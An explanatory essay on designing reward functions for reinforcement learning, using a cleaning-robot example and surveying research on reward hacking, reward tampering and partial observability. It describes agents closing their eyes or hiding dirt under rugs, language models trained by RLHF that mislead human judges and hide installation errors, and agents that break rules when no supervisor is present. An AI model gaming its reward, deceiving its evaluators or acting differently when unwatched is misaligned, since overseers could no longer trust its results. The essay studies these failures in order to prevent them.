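# Designing reward functions that capture what the designer meant

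## Reward functions, the cleaning robot and what designers mean

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an AI system does or brings about. Designers write one when they train a system by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the system tries things out and shifts towards whatever has scored higher. The designer specifies how to score the results without spelling out how to do the task, and training searches for behaviour that scores well. Training can find solutions that the designer could never have described if the scoring rule matches the task closely, but a loose match can lead to behaviour that scores well and leaves the task undone.

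### How reward drives learning

The system that acts is the agent, and everything it acts upon is its environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate many of the ways that training an agent can go wrong. The robot is the agent here, and the office is its environment. At each time step the office is in some state, which includes the positions of the robot and the dirt. The robot takes an action, such as driving forward or wiping. The office then changes to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, which is a single number, such as one point for wiping up a mess. The robot's policy is its way of choosing actions in each situation. A policy usually gives each available action a probability, and learning adjusts the probabilities so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

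"More reward" means more in the long run. Training aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, and an agent may therefore pass up a point now for several later. Where a task has no natural end the plain sum can grow without limit, so designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The sum includes only rewards, so anything the designer cares about but did not score is left out of it.

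Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model. No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so developers collect human judgements, typically of which of two answers is better, and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described the general approach as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from how to achieve it, which the agent works out. The approach assumes that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour.

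A reward model has seen only a limited sample of answers, and its scores deserve most trust on answers like those. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, training then maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the base policy, which is the model before this round of training. An answer that has become much more probable than it was under the base policy receives a penalty, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

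### Intent, true reward and proxy reward

The designer's wishes for the office robot are informal and mostly unspoken. Nobody would think to write down, for example, that the robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. The true reward is the score that would express this intent exactly. The robot learns only from the proxy reward, which the designer writes or trains from human judgements.

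Leike and colleagues argue that a true reward function exists even for a task as vague as "clean the office properly". Their argument starts from the set of all histories, meaning complete sequences of actions and observations, in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If that set is not empty, a reward function can give a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to the set. Any policy that is optimal for this function stays inside the set with probability 1. The argument is sound, but it is of little help in designing a cleaning robot's reward because it takes the set of good histories as given. They note that it also leaves open whether a reward model could represent such a function, whether it could learn the function from a reasonable amount of data, and whether what it learned would generalize to new situations.

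Another obstacle is that the real objective can take too long to evaluate. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the robot's real objective might be something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No user will do that for each of the thousands of attempts that training needs, so the designer uses a quicker measure, such as whether the user looks pleased on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Such substitutes are also common outside robotics. Leike and colleagues point to BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, and to the inception score for computer-generated images. They call both poor proxies for actual performance and say they yield degenerate results when a system optimizes them directly.

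### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming or simply gaming, is scoring well on the proxy reward in ways that defeat the designer's intent. Despite these names, the agent need not be trying to cheat. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a common programming error, in the code that computes its reward. The designer would call this a bug, but for the learning process it is a feature of the environment like any other, and exploiting it is a valid way to earn reward.

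Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment from Ibarz and others that shows what reward hacking looks like. The experimenters trained a reward model for a game, froze it, and then used it to train a new agent from scratch. During that training, the agent's return according to the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

An agent that merely fails to learn looks different because its proxy return stays low as well. Rewards may be too rare or of the wrong order of magnitude, or the agent may never try the action that would earn a reward. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap and note that it can occur even when the reward function is correct. Amodei and colleagues define accidents caused by a wrong reward function as those where maximizing the objective leads to bad results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Better learning closes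 the reward-result gap, but when the reward function is wrong, it may only help the agent find the flaw sooner.

An agent that alters the reward mechanism itself is harder to classify. Some physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could in principle interfere with it and assign itself a high score. Amodei and colleagues, who use the older name wireheading, count this as a form of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues do too, but they divide reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in the reward function as written, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different fixes. A more accurate reward function prevents gaming, at least in principle, but an agent that can overwrite the function can overwrite an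 accurate one just as easily, so preventing tampering depends on the integrity of the software and hardware. Reward function design therefore mostly addresses gaming.

The line between tampering with a reward and exploiting a badly chosen one is blurry. Leike and colleagues include the reward model's input observations among the things an agent might tamper with, so by their account a robot that covers its own camera is tampering. Amodei and colleagues attribute the same act to a badly chosen reward.

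### The office robot's three faulty rewards

Amodei and colleagues give the robot several plausible rewards in turn, and three of them are worth setting out.

- The designer rewards the robot for not seeing any messes. It closes its eyes. The proxy scores the robot's view of the office, and the intent concerned the office.
- The designer rewards the robot for each mess it cleans. It makes new messes so as to clean them. The proxy counts work done, and the designer wanted the condition that the work normally produces.
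- The designer notices that under ordinary circumstances the robot's success goes up in proportion to the cleaning supplies it consumes, and rewards it for using bleach. It pours bleach down the drain. The proxy scores something that accompanies cleaning only as long as nobody optimizes for it.

Someone watching an ordinary robot on a typical day would see nothing wrong with any of the three rewards. Amodei and colleagues identify six sources of such failures and propose ten remedies.

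| | Name | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Partially observed goals | The task concerns the state of the world, which the agent can confirm only through imperfect perception |
| Source | Complicated systems | The more complex the agent and its strategies, the likelier it is that some workable hack exists |
| Source | Abstract rewards | The reward relies on learned concepts, and unusual inputs can fool the network that learned them |
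| Source | Goodhart's law | A measure that correlates with the task stops doing so under strong optimization |
| Source | Feedback loops | Part of the objective amplifies itself, as when popular advertisements get larger type and so more clicks |
| Source | Environmental embedding | A physical device computes the reward, and the agent can tamper with it |
| Remedy | Adversarial reward functions | Make the reward function an agent too, one that hunts for behaviour wrongly scored as good |
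| Remedy | Model lookahead | Score the states the agent plans to reach, so that a plan to overwrite the reward already costs it |
| Remedy | Adversarial blinding | Keep the agent from modelling how its reward arises |
| Remedy | Careful engineering | Verify and test the code, and isolate the agent from its reward signal |
| Remedy | Reward capping | Limit the maximum reward |
| Remedy | Counterexample resistance | Harden the learned parts of the reward against inputs that fool them |
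| Remedy | Multiple rewards | Combine several measures by average, minimum or quantile |
| Remedy | Reward pretraining | Learn the reward function in advance and then fix it |
| Remedy | Variable indifference | Have the agent optimize some variables and leave others alone |
| Remedy | Trip wires | Plant a monitored weakness and stop the agent if it exploits it |

The six sources overlap. Amodei and colleagues call feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law. Their example of a robot that makes messes so it can clean them up appears before the list, and they never assign it to a source. Goodhart's law seems the nearest fit, since the number of messes cleaned is a good guide to a clean office only while the robot is not creating them. The ten remedies also vary in what they address. Model lookahead is aimed at tampering, trip wires detect hacking but do not prevent it, and a cap on reward,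 as Amodei and colleagues acknowledge, would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. They tested none of the remedies, but offered them as preliminary ideas and asked for experiments that could provoke the problem and try out solutions.

Amodei and colleagues suggest that it may be more fruitful to see wrong objectives as the product of general causes, such as partial observation, which make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. A sceptic could instead see each failure as one designer's blunder, with little in common with the others, and conclude that designers need to be more competent. If the causes are general, research on them can help across many tasks at once, which case-by-case patching cannot do. Amodei and colleagues support their view with examples from unrelated fields. In one, a genetic algorithm evolved a circuit that was meant to keep time but instead became a radio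 that picked up the emissions of a nearby computer.

The claim is modest ("may be", "if this is the case"), and the support for it is suggestive at best, since a collection of anecdotes cannot show how many failures each cause accounts for. Some failures are individual mistakes, and the buffer overflow is an obvious example. Amodei and colleagues also concede that in the simple systems of 2016, designers could often notice a broken reward and easily replace it. They expected this to become harder as reward functions grew more complicated and agents acted over longer periods. Still, the three robot examples do support their view, because each mistake is easy to make and even a competent designer may lack a better sensor.

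### Russell and Norvig's rule

Textbook advice older than the robot seems to resolve at least one of these cases. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) suggest that the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift is a plausible measure of a vacuuming agent's performance. They warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for", because some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition the warning is in the main text, and the agent dumps its dirt back on the floor and starts again. Russell and Norvig draw a general rule from this: designers should choose the measure "according to what one actually wants in the environment", and not according to how they think the agent should behave. The vacuum cleaner would then get a point for each clean square at each time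 step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise.

For example, suppose the floor has three messes, cleaning a mess or spilling a new one takes one step, and γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Return at one point per mess cleaned | Return at one point per step with the whole floor clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up, then stop | 2.71 | 8.10 |
| Clean up, then spill and re-clean for ever | 6.16 | 4.26 |

The robot that spills gets more than twice as much reward as the one that doesn't when the reward is for cleaning, but less when the reward is for a clean floor.

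The rule deals with a robot that makes messes, but not with one that avoids seeing them. A designer who wants a clean office will naturally follow the rule by rewarding the robot when its camera shows no messes, and the robot can then earn the reward by not looking. Russell and Norvig noted in the same 1995 footnote that how clean the floor is matters most, but is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. Their textbook has outside observers judge the environment, because an agent that judged its own success could get a perfect score by deluding itself. This works in a world of two squares where the reader can see both. In a real office, the observers need eyes or instruments, which can also miss things, and a designer who cannot afford them is likely to reward something easier to measure, such as how much bleach the robot uses.

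Even with perfect instruments, the designer would still have to specify which state is wanted. The chapter notes that a steady, mediocre cleaner and an energetic one that takes long breaks can produce the same average cleanliness, which doesn't show which is better. *What Is AI?*, from a later edition of the textbook, gives the example of a self-driving car whose objective is to reach the destination safely. Any road carries some risk, so a strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it must brake. The textbook concludes that supplying a machine with a fully specified objective, which it calls the standard model of AI, is "probably not the right model in the long run".

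Designers also have a practical reason to depart from the rule. An agent learns only from the rewards it receives, and a robot that gets its only point when the entire office is spotless may never receive that point. Its designer will soon be tempted to reward wiping. Leike and colleagues accept that a reward may have to suit the agent's particular shortcomings, for instance by steering it away from unsafe states, instead of purely capturing what people want.

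## Goals that the reward can observe only in part

A goal is partially observed when it concerns the state of the world and the reward function can check that state only through incomplete or fallible observations. Reinforcement learning theory often allows for an agent that sees only part of its environment, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it usually assumes the agent experiences the reward directly. When the goal is a clean office, no such reward exists, so someone has to derive one from a camera image, a dirt sensor or a manager's glance round the room.

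Such a reading can differ from the real state of the office in three ways. A sensor may miss part of the world, as when no camera covers the kitchen. The agent may control what the sensor detects, by turning the camera away or covering a stain with a rug. If a person gives the score, they may see only part of the work or lack the time to review all of it.

A blind spot in the reward leads, by itself, to neglect. If the reward doesn't measure dirt in the kitchen, a cleaning robot has no reason to clean there, but also no reason to make a mess. It gains a reason to make one if it can push dirt into the kitchen from other rooms, because pushing may be quicker than cleaning and improves the score just as much.

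### What closed eyes earn

Suppose the office has four messes, each takes three steps to clean, and an episode (one training attempt) lasts twelve steps. The robot carries the only camera and cannot clean with its eyes closed. At the end of each step it receives minus one for every mess the camera shows. An honest robot sees four messes at the end of steps 1 and 2, three at the end of steps 3 to 5, two at steps 6 to 8, one at steps 9 to 11 and none at step 12:

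−(2×4 + 3×3 + 3×2 + 3×1 + 0) = −26

A robot that closes its eyes during the first step scores 0, the highest total this reward allows, so capping the reward would not stop it.

If the reward counts every mess, whether or not the camera shows it, the robot with closed eyes loses a point for each of four messes at each of twelve steps and scores −48. The honest robot still scores −26, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But to penalize unseen messes, the reward function has to keep track of things it cannot currently observe.

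The standard tool for this is a belief state, which gives every possible state of the world a probability in light of all the actions and observations so far. After an action a and a new observation o, the probability of being in state s′ becomes

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the office will have changed since the last step. The factor P(o | s′) then favours the states that best explain what the camera shows, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A closed camera gives the same dark image whatever is on the floor, so P(o | s′) is the same for every state and the prediction stands. Messes do not vanish unaided. If the robot saw four before it closed its eyes, its belief state still contains four. The reward is then the average of the true reward R over the belief state:

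r(b) = Σₛ b(s) R(s)

In the example this comes to −4 at every step, and so to −48.

This reward depends only on past actions and observations, because the belief state does. Its expected total equals that of the true reward under any policy. If the robot closes its eyes, its estimate becomes less certain but, on average, no more favourable. Amodei and colleagues cite the general result that there is always a reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. They add that this function often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is "prohibitively hard to use in practice".

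In the office example, a floor divided into 100 squares, each clean or dirty, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and a full belief state assigns a probability to each. The designer also has to know how often people spill coffee, whether anyone else cleans up, and how often the camera mistakes a shadow for a stain. The formula also contains R, so it works only if someone can say how good each state is.

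Simpler versions reopen the loophole. For example, the reward could count each mess the camera has seen until the camera shows that the spot is clean. A robot that closes its eyes before its first look then has no messes counted against it, so it scores 0 again. A proper belief state would start from how dirty offices usually are and penalize the robot for the messes its office probably contains. If that estimate is too low, the robot has an incentive to close its eyes, in proportion to the error.

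### The delusion box and the bucket

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes the general case of an agent that controls its own inputs. Its delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent modify observations from the environment before they reach it. Part of each action is a program that determines how the box modifies them. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged.

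The agents in the paper are idealized reasoners modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and that no real computer could run. An agent that seeks reward programs the box to deliver the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau show this by comparing the value of using the box with the value of leaving it alone. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than p per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than p × r̄ + (1 − p), even assuming that a world without a box always gives the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. If the agent expects half the maximum reward from leaving the box alone, the threshold is two thirds.

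Other objectives do little better. An agent with a fixed goal feeds itself the shortest series of observations that would count as reaching it, and an agent scored on predicting its inputs makes them predictable. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which gains when an observation rules out environments it had thought possible. It doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from inputs it makes itself. Not all of these results have rigorous proofs, so Ring and Orseau present them as statements with supporting arguments. A knowledge-seeking agent would also be little help in cleaning an office, because an agent whose only goal is to learn about dirt has no reason to remove it.

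A more practical reply is to define the agent's objective over its model of the world instead of over its inputs. Hibbard developed this idea in 2012 as model-based utility functions, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends it. Such a robot predicts that the messes will still be there after it closes its eyes, so it gains nothing by closing them. The approach is closely related to the belief-state reward and needs an accurate model for the same reason. The paper's defence is that agents with inaccurate models have simpler and more serious problems anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point, but an agent that plans with its model will seek out states that the model wrongly rates as a clean office, so these errors do damage out of proportion to their number.

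*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested ordinary learning agents on a small version of the problem. A gridworld is a simulated board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In this one, the agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their cells, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent that steps into it gets the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

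The team trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 random seeds each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward by altering their observations, but scored poorly on the hidden measure. The result shows that ordinary training leads agents to exploit such an opportunity when it is available, even without the unlimited reasoning of Ring and Orseau's agents. It does not show how often such opportunities arise, because the team put the bucket there on purpose.

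Leike and colleagues object to their own test because the agent has no way to know that the bucket is a cheat. All the plants appear watered after the agent steps into the bucket cell, but they would also appear watered if that step had turned on a sprinkler, which would be an ingenious solution. The reward is the same in both cases, so the agent needs information from elsewhere. They point to work by Everitt and others on decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn about the reward of a state without being in that state. Information about the bucket cell from outside it would contradict what the agent perceives inside, and with several such sources the agent can detect and discard the corrupted observation.

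### CleaningGridWorld

The experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) comes closer still to the office robot. It uses a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and one disposal bin. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the agent's cell or, if the agent is at the bin, drops the dirt it is carrying into the bin. The agent can carry one piece at a time.

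The proxy reward imitates a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not read as dirty, including empty cells and cells with a rug. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin. There are 25 cells, but the bin does not count, so the highest possible reading is 24. Four cells hold dirt at the start, so the first reading is 20. Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts and got nearly the same sensor reading from both. The policy that covered dirt reached 24.0 and made no deliveries, while the one that delivered dirt reached 23.9 on average and made 3.6 deliveries out of a possible four.

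Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its reward was the change in the sensor's reading plus a bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. The bonus took a form that doesn't change which policy is best. The trained agent ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. It had covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

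A second agent received the same reward, minus 2 points each time it covered dirt and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering dirt therefore earned one point from the sensor but lost two to the penalty. This agent also ended with a proxy reward of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

Osei supports the penalty by showing that, in every episode, the total rise in the sensor's reading equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. Deriving this only requires following each piece of dirt to the end of the episode.

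| What happens to the dirt | Proxy (rise in reading) | True (deliveries) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost, and since each piece of dirt meets exactly one of these fates, the totals obey the same equation:

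proxy = true + cost

If a hard limit prevented the agent from ever incurring a cost above K, the true reward in any episode would be at least the proxy reward minus K. Osei derives this guarantee but did not train an agent under such a limit.

The penalized agent's totals are 3 = 2 + 1. The cost of 1 means that it was still carrying a piece of dirt when the episode ended, although Osei says its policy involves no abandonment. The proxy-only agent's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its sensor reading of 23 is a rise of 3, but Osei gives a total of 2 = 0 + 2. A third piece picked up and never delivered would explain the reading, but it would also raise the cost to 3.

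Discounting may have weakened the penalty for undelivered dirt. The agent earns its point when it picks up the dirt but receives the penalty only at the end. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is fourteen steps away counts for about 0.98, slightly less than the point already earned. Ignoring the bonus for approaching dirt, the agent therefore did better by picking up dirt early and carrying it to the end than by leaving it on the floor, though delivering it was better still. Osei instead attributes the unfinished work to a tendency to move back and forth near the edges of the grid.

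The comparison between the two agents is also uneven. The penalized agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every batch it learned from came from 20 demonstrations of actual cleaning. Osei added the demonstrations because random exploration finds covering immediately but rarely completes the moves needed to get dirt to the bin. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward then fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent. The penalty removed the incentive to cover dirt, but the agent seems to have needed the demonstrations to learn what to do instead. Giving both agents the demonstrations and the longer training could isolate the penalty's effect. Osei trained and tested on a single layout and makes no claim about others.

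A deeper limitation is that Osei knew both exploits before writing the penalty. Rearranging the identity gives true = proxy − cost, so anyone who can compute the cost can compute the true reward. Osei correctly stresses that the agent never receives the true reward during training, but the cost supplies the same information. The penalized reward is in effect a small instance of the equivalent reward over actions and observations. It is short enough to write down here because the program records every rug the agent puts down. In a real office, someone would have to find out whether there is dirt under a rug, which the cheap sensor could not do.

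### Judges who see part of the work

When a person supplies the score, the instrument is that person's impression of what happened. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains a reward model on people's judgements, normally treats the impression as accurate. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what it learns when the judge sees only part of an episode. They assume that the judge sees observations o, forms a belief B(e′ | o) about which episode e′ produced them, and favours observations in proportion to how good the believed episodes are on average. What training then maximizes is

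G_obs(e) = Σ B(e′ | o(e)) G(e′)

where G is the true return and o(e) is what the judge sees of episode e. The policy learns to produce episodes that look good.

An episode can look better to the judge than it was, which the paper calls overestimation, or worse, which it calls underestimation. Each error has a corresponding failure. In deceptive inflation, a policy gains approval and increases the average overestimation. In overjustification, a policy reduces the underestimation but does worse at the task because of what it does to convince the judge. As with reward hacking, neither definition requires intent.

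The office robot can commit both. A trusting manager who assumes the office is clean when the camera feed is dark rates the closed-eyes episode at 0, although its true score is −48. A sceptical manager might count every mess as present until the robot has spent a step showing her the clean spot. If the robot cleans all four messes, it has no time to show her any of the clean spots, so she rates the episode at −48, although its true score is −26. She gives a higher rating, −33, if the robot shows her each clean spot before moving on to the next mess. But this takes four steps per mess, so one mess remains at the end and the true score falls to −30.

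Lang and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, at least one of the two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification, must occur. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, that the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and that the best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best then has a higher judged score and a lower true score than the best policy, so the gap between its judged and true scores is wider. This gap equals the judge's overestimation minus the judge's underestimation, so it can widen only if overestimation rises, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation falls, which is overjustification. The proof covers policies that training has fully optimized, and it depends on the judge not knowing how the agent behaves. A judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct ratings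 even without watching.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software. It can have the system discard error messages, so the user sees an empty log. If the user tends to assume that an empty log means the assistant did not try, and rarely suspects that it failed and hid the error, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In the opposite case, the user doubts that an empty log means success, and the assistant learns to print long reports that nobody wants to read. The team simulated both cases with an artificial user. The assistant's behaviour switched where their formulas predicted, except in four settings of the long-report case.

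In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. The models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote programs, with 250 questions for each task. The judges had three minutes for each answer, too little to read the whole passage carefully, or ten minutes for each program. Nothing in the task was hidden from them, so only time and skill limited what they could observe. They did not know which version of a model had produced an answer. After training, correctness had barely changed, but approval had risen in all three set-ups, as had the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as right.

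| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on public chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests standing in for a human check | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

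After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented evidence that the judges found more convincing. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all of the few tests the judges wrote. Less diligent judging does not explain the result. The judges used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training, spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), and earned more money for correct verdicts.

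Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled the judges far less often when they were wrong. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect. The study covered two tasks and judges of similar skill, who gave only a verdict of right or wrong. More expert judges or more detailed feedback might reduce the effect.

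Lang and colleagues examined whether training can correct for what the judge cannot see when the reward learner is given an exact model of how the judge forms beliefs. Even with unlimited comparisons, the learner cannot always recover the true return, because two return functions that have the same average under each of the judge's beliefs produce identical feedback. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed the error messages, so the learner can infer only an average value for the two cases. The team tried the method in four simulated settings where ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that, where no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

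Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging from video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they approved the wrong behaviour. If the learner knew what the judges believed, it could infer that they approved of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

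Writing down a person's beliefs about entire episodes is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré describe the judge's belief by a short list of features, such as how far the ball was grasped, each with a strength and a value to the judge. The same description covers a judge who has seen everything but cannot evaluate it, like someone reading a mathematical proof beyond their competence. The learner can recover the judge's values completely if the observations produce beliefs diverse enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Since nobody has a full list of a person's features, they propose using the internal representations of large AI models as a substitute. The paper is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

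### Three rules tried on the robot

These studies suggest three rules for the designer. The reward should depend on verified completion, not on a lack of evidence of failure. The sensor should be outside the agent's control. Missing information should never count as success. We can test these rules on the example with four messes by adding another policy, in which the robot throws a rug over each mess, taking one step per mess, and then stops. A rug hides dirt without removing it, so the true scores are −26 for cleaning and −48 for each kind of cheating.

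| Reward | Clean honestly | Close the eyes | Use rugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step for each mess seen, camera on the robot | −26 | 0 | −6 |
| −1 per step for each mess seen, camera on the ceiling | −26 | −48 | −6 |
| −1 per step for each spot not seen to be clean, where a rug passes for clean floor | −26 | −48 | −6 |
| −1 per step for each spot not seen to be clean, where a rug counts as blocking the view | −26 | −48 | −48 |
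| +1 per step for each mess now in the bin | 22 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the camera to the ceiling stops a cleaning robot from earning reward by closing its eyes, but the robot can still hide a mess under a rug because it controls the scene in front of the camera. Keeping a model from controlling what human judges see is even harder, because the model writes the answers they inspect. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had access to their judges only through those answers.

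Scoring missing information as failure works only if the reward function can detect that information is missing. It can easily recognize a dark image, but it can mistake a rug for the floor underneath. The rule also has a drawback that the table does not show. As with the sceptical manager, if proving that a spot is clean takes time, the robot will spend time on proof that it could have spent on cleaning. How strictly to apply the rule therefore depends on how easily the agent can prove that it has done the work.

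Rewarding what is in the bin gives the correct order in all three columns. Russell and Norvig's rule also applies here, so the reward has to depend on what the bin holds now, not on the number of deliveries. It also has to distinguish dirt from other material, since a reward based only on weight would also reward putting clean printer paper in the bin. Verification therefore moves the problem to a place that may be easier to observe well, but the designer still has to check that it is.

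Where full verification is too much work to perform every time, Amodei and colleagues suggest combining a frequent, easily obtained signal with occasional thorough checks, so that the agent learns when the frequent signal can be trusted. Hiding a mess under the rug would then break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, and the agent would have reason to avoid it. Suppose an inspector visits after a fraction p of episodes and fines the robot F points for each mess she finds. Closing its eyes gains the robot 26 points over honest cleaning but incurs an average fine of 4pF, so honest cleaning scores higher on average when pF is greater than 6.5. If she inspects one episode in ten, the fine has to exceed 65 points per mess.

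If a designer inspects an agent's work only some of the time, the agent must not be able to tell when an inspection is coming. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, a supervisor was present in half of the episodes and punished a forbidden shortcut with a loss of 30 points. The agents could see whether the supervisor was there, and both of the algorithms tested learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues suggested randomized inspections but did not test them.

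## Rewards that omit or misweight part of the goal

Designers list the features they want a reward to score and give each a weight, but they usually leave out some of what they care about. The reward can then fail even when its sensors miss nothing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such a list to a contract between people, which cannot cover every situation either, and argues that the gaps are fundamental and "not merely the result of poor engineering". A human cleaner whose contract mentions only floors will still not block the fire exit with a bin, because people consider what their community thinks is wrong, but a robot trained on the same list has no reason to keep the exit clear.

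### Hackable rewards and the three-room house

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for when an imperfect list could mislead. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

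A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if, among the policies under consideration, switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Whether a pair is unhackable therefore depends heavily on which policies are considered.

One example is a household robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of rooms to clean, and its return is the total value of those rooms.

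| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Choices that the two rewards rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

In the last row, the proxy counts rooms. The attic and bedroom together earn 2 and the kitchen earns 1, but the true values are 2.5 and 3. A robot with time for all three rooms would clean them all under either reward. The misweighting causes harm only if the robot has to choose, for example because the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together.

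For a designer to leave details out of a proxy reward safely, their combined value must not exceed the smallest difference between any two unequal proxy totals. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser condition, that the omitted details together matter less than any single listed detail. This works when the listed details have equal values, but not in general. Suppose a cleaning robot's proxy correctly gives 1 for the attic and 1.5 for the bedroom but omits the kitchen, which is worth only 0.7. The proxy ranks cleaning the bedroom alone (1.5) above cleaning the attic and kitchen (1), although the true reward for the attic and kitchen is higher, at 1.7.

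Even the two safe rows in the table become hackable if the robot can act at random. In the first row, the proxy omits the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, has an average return of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders.

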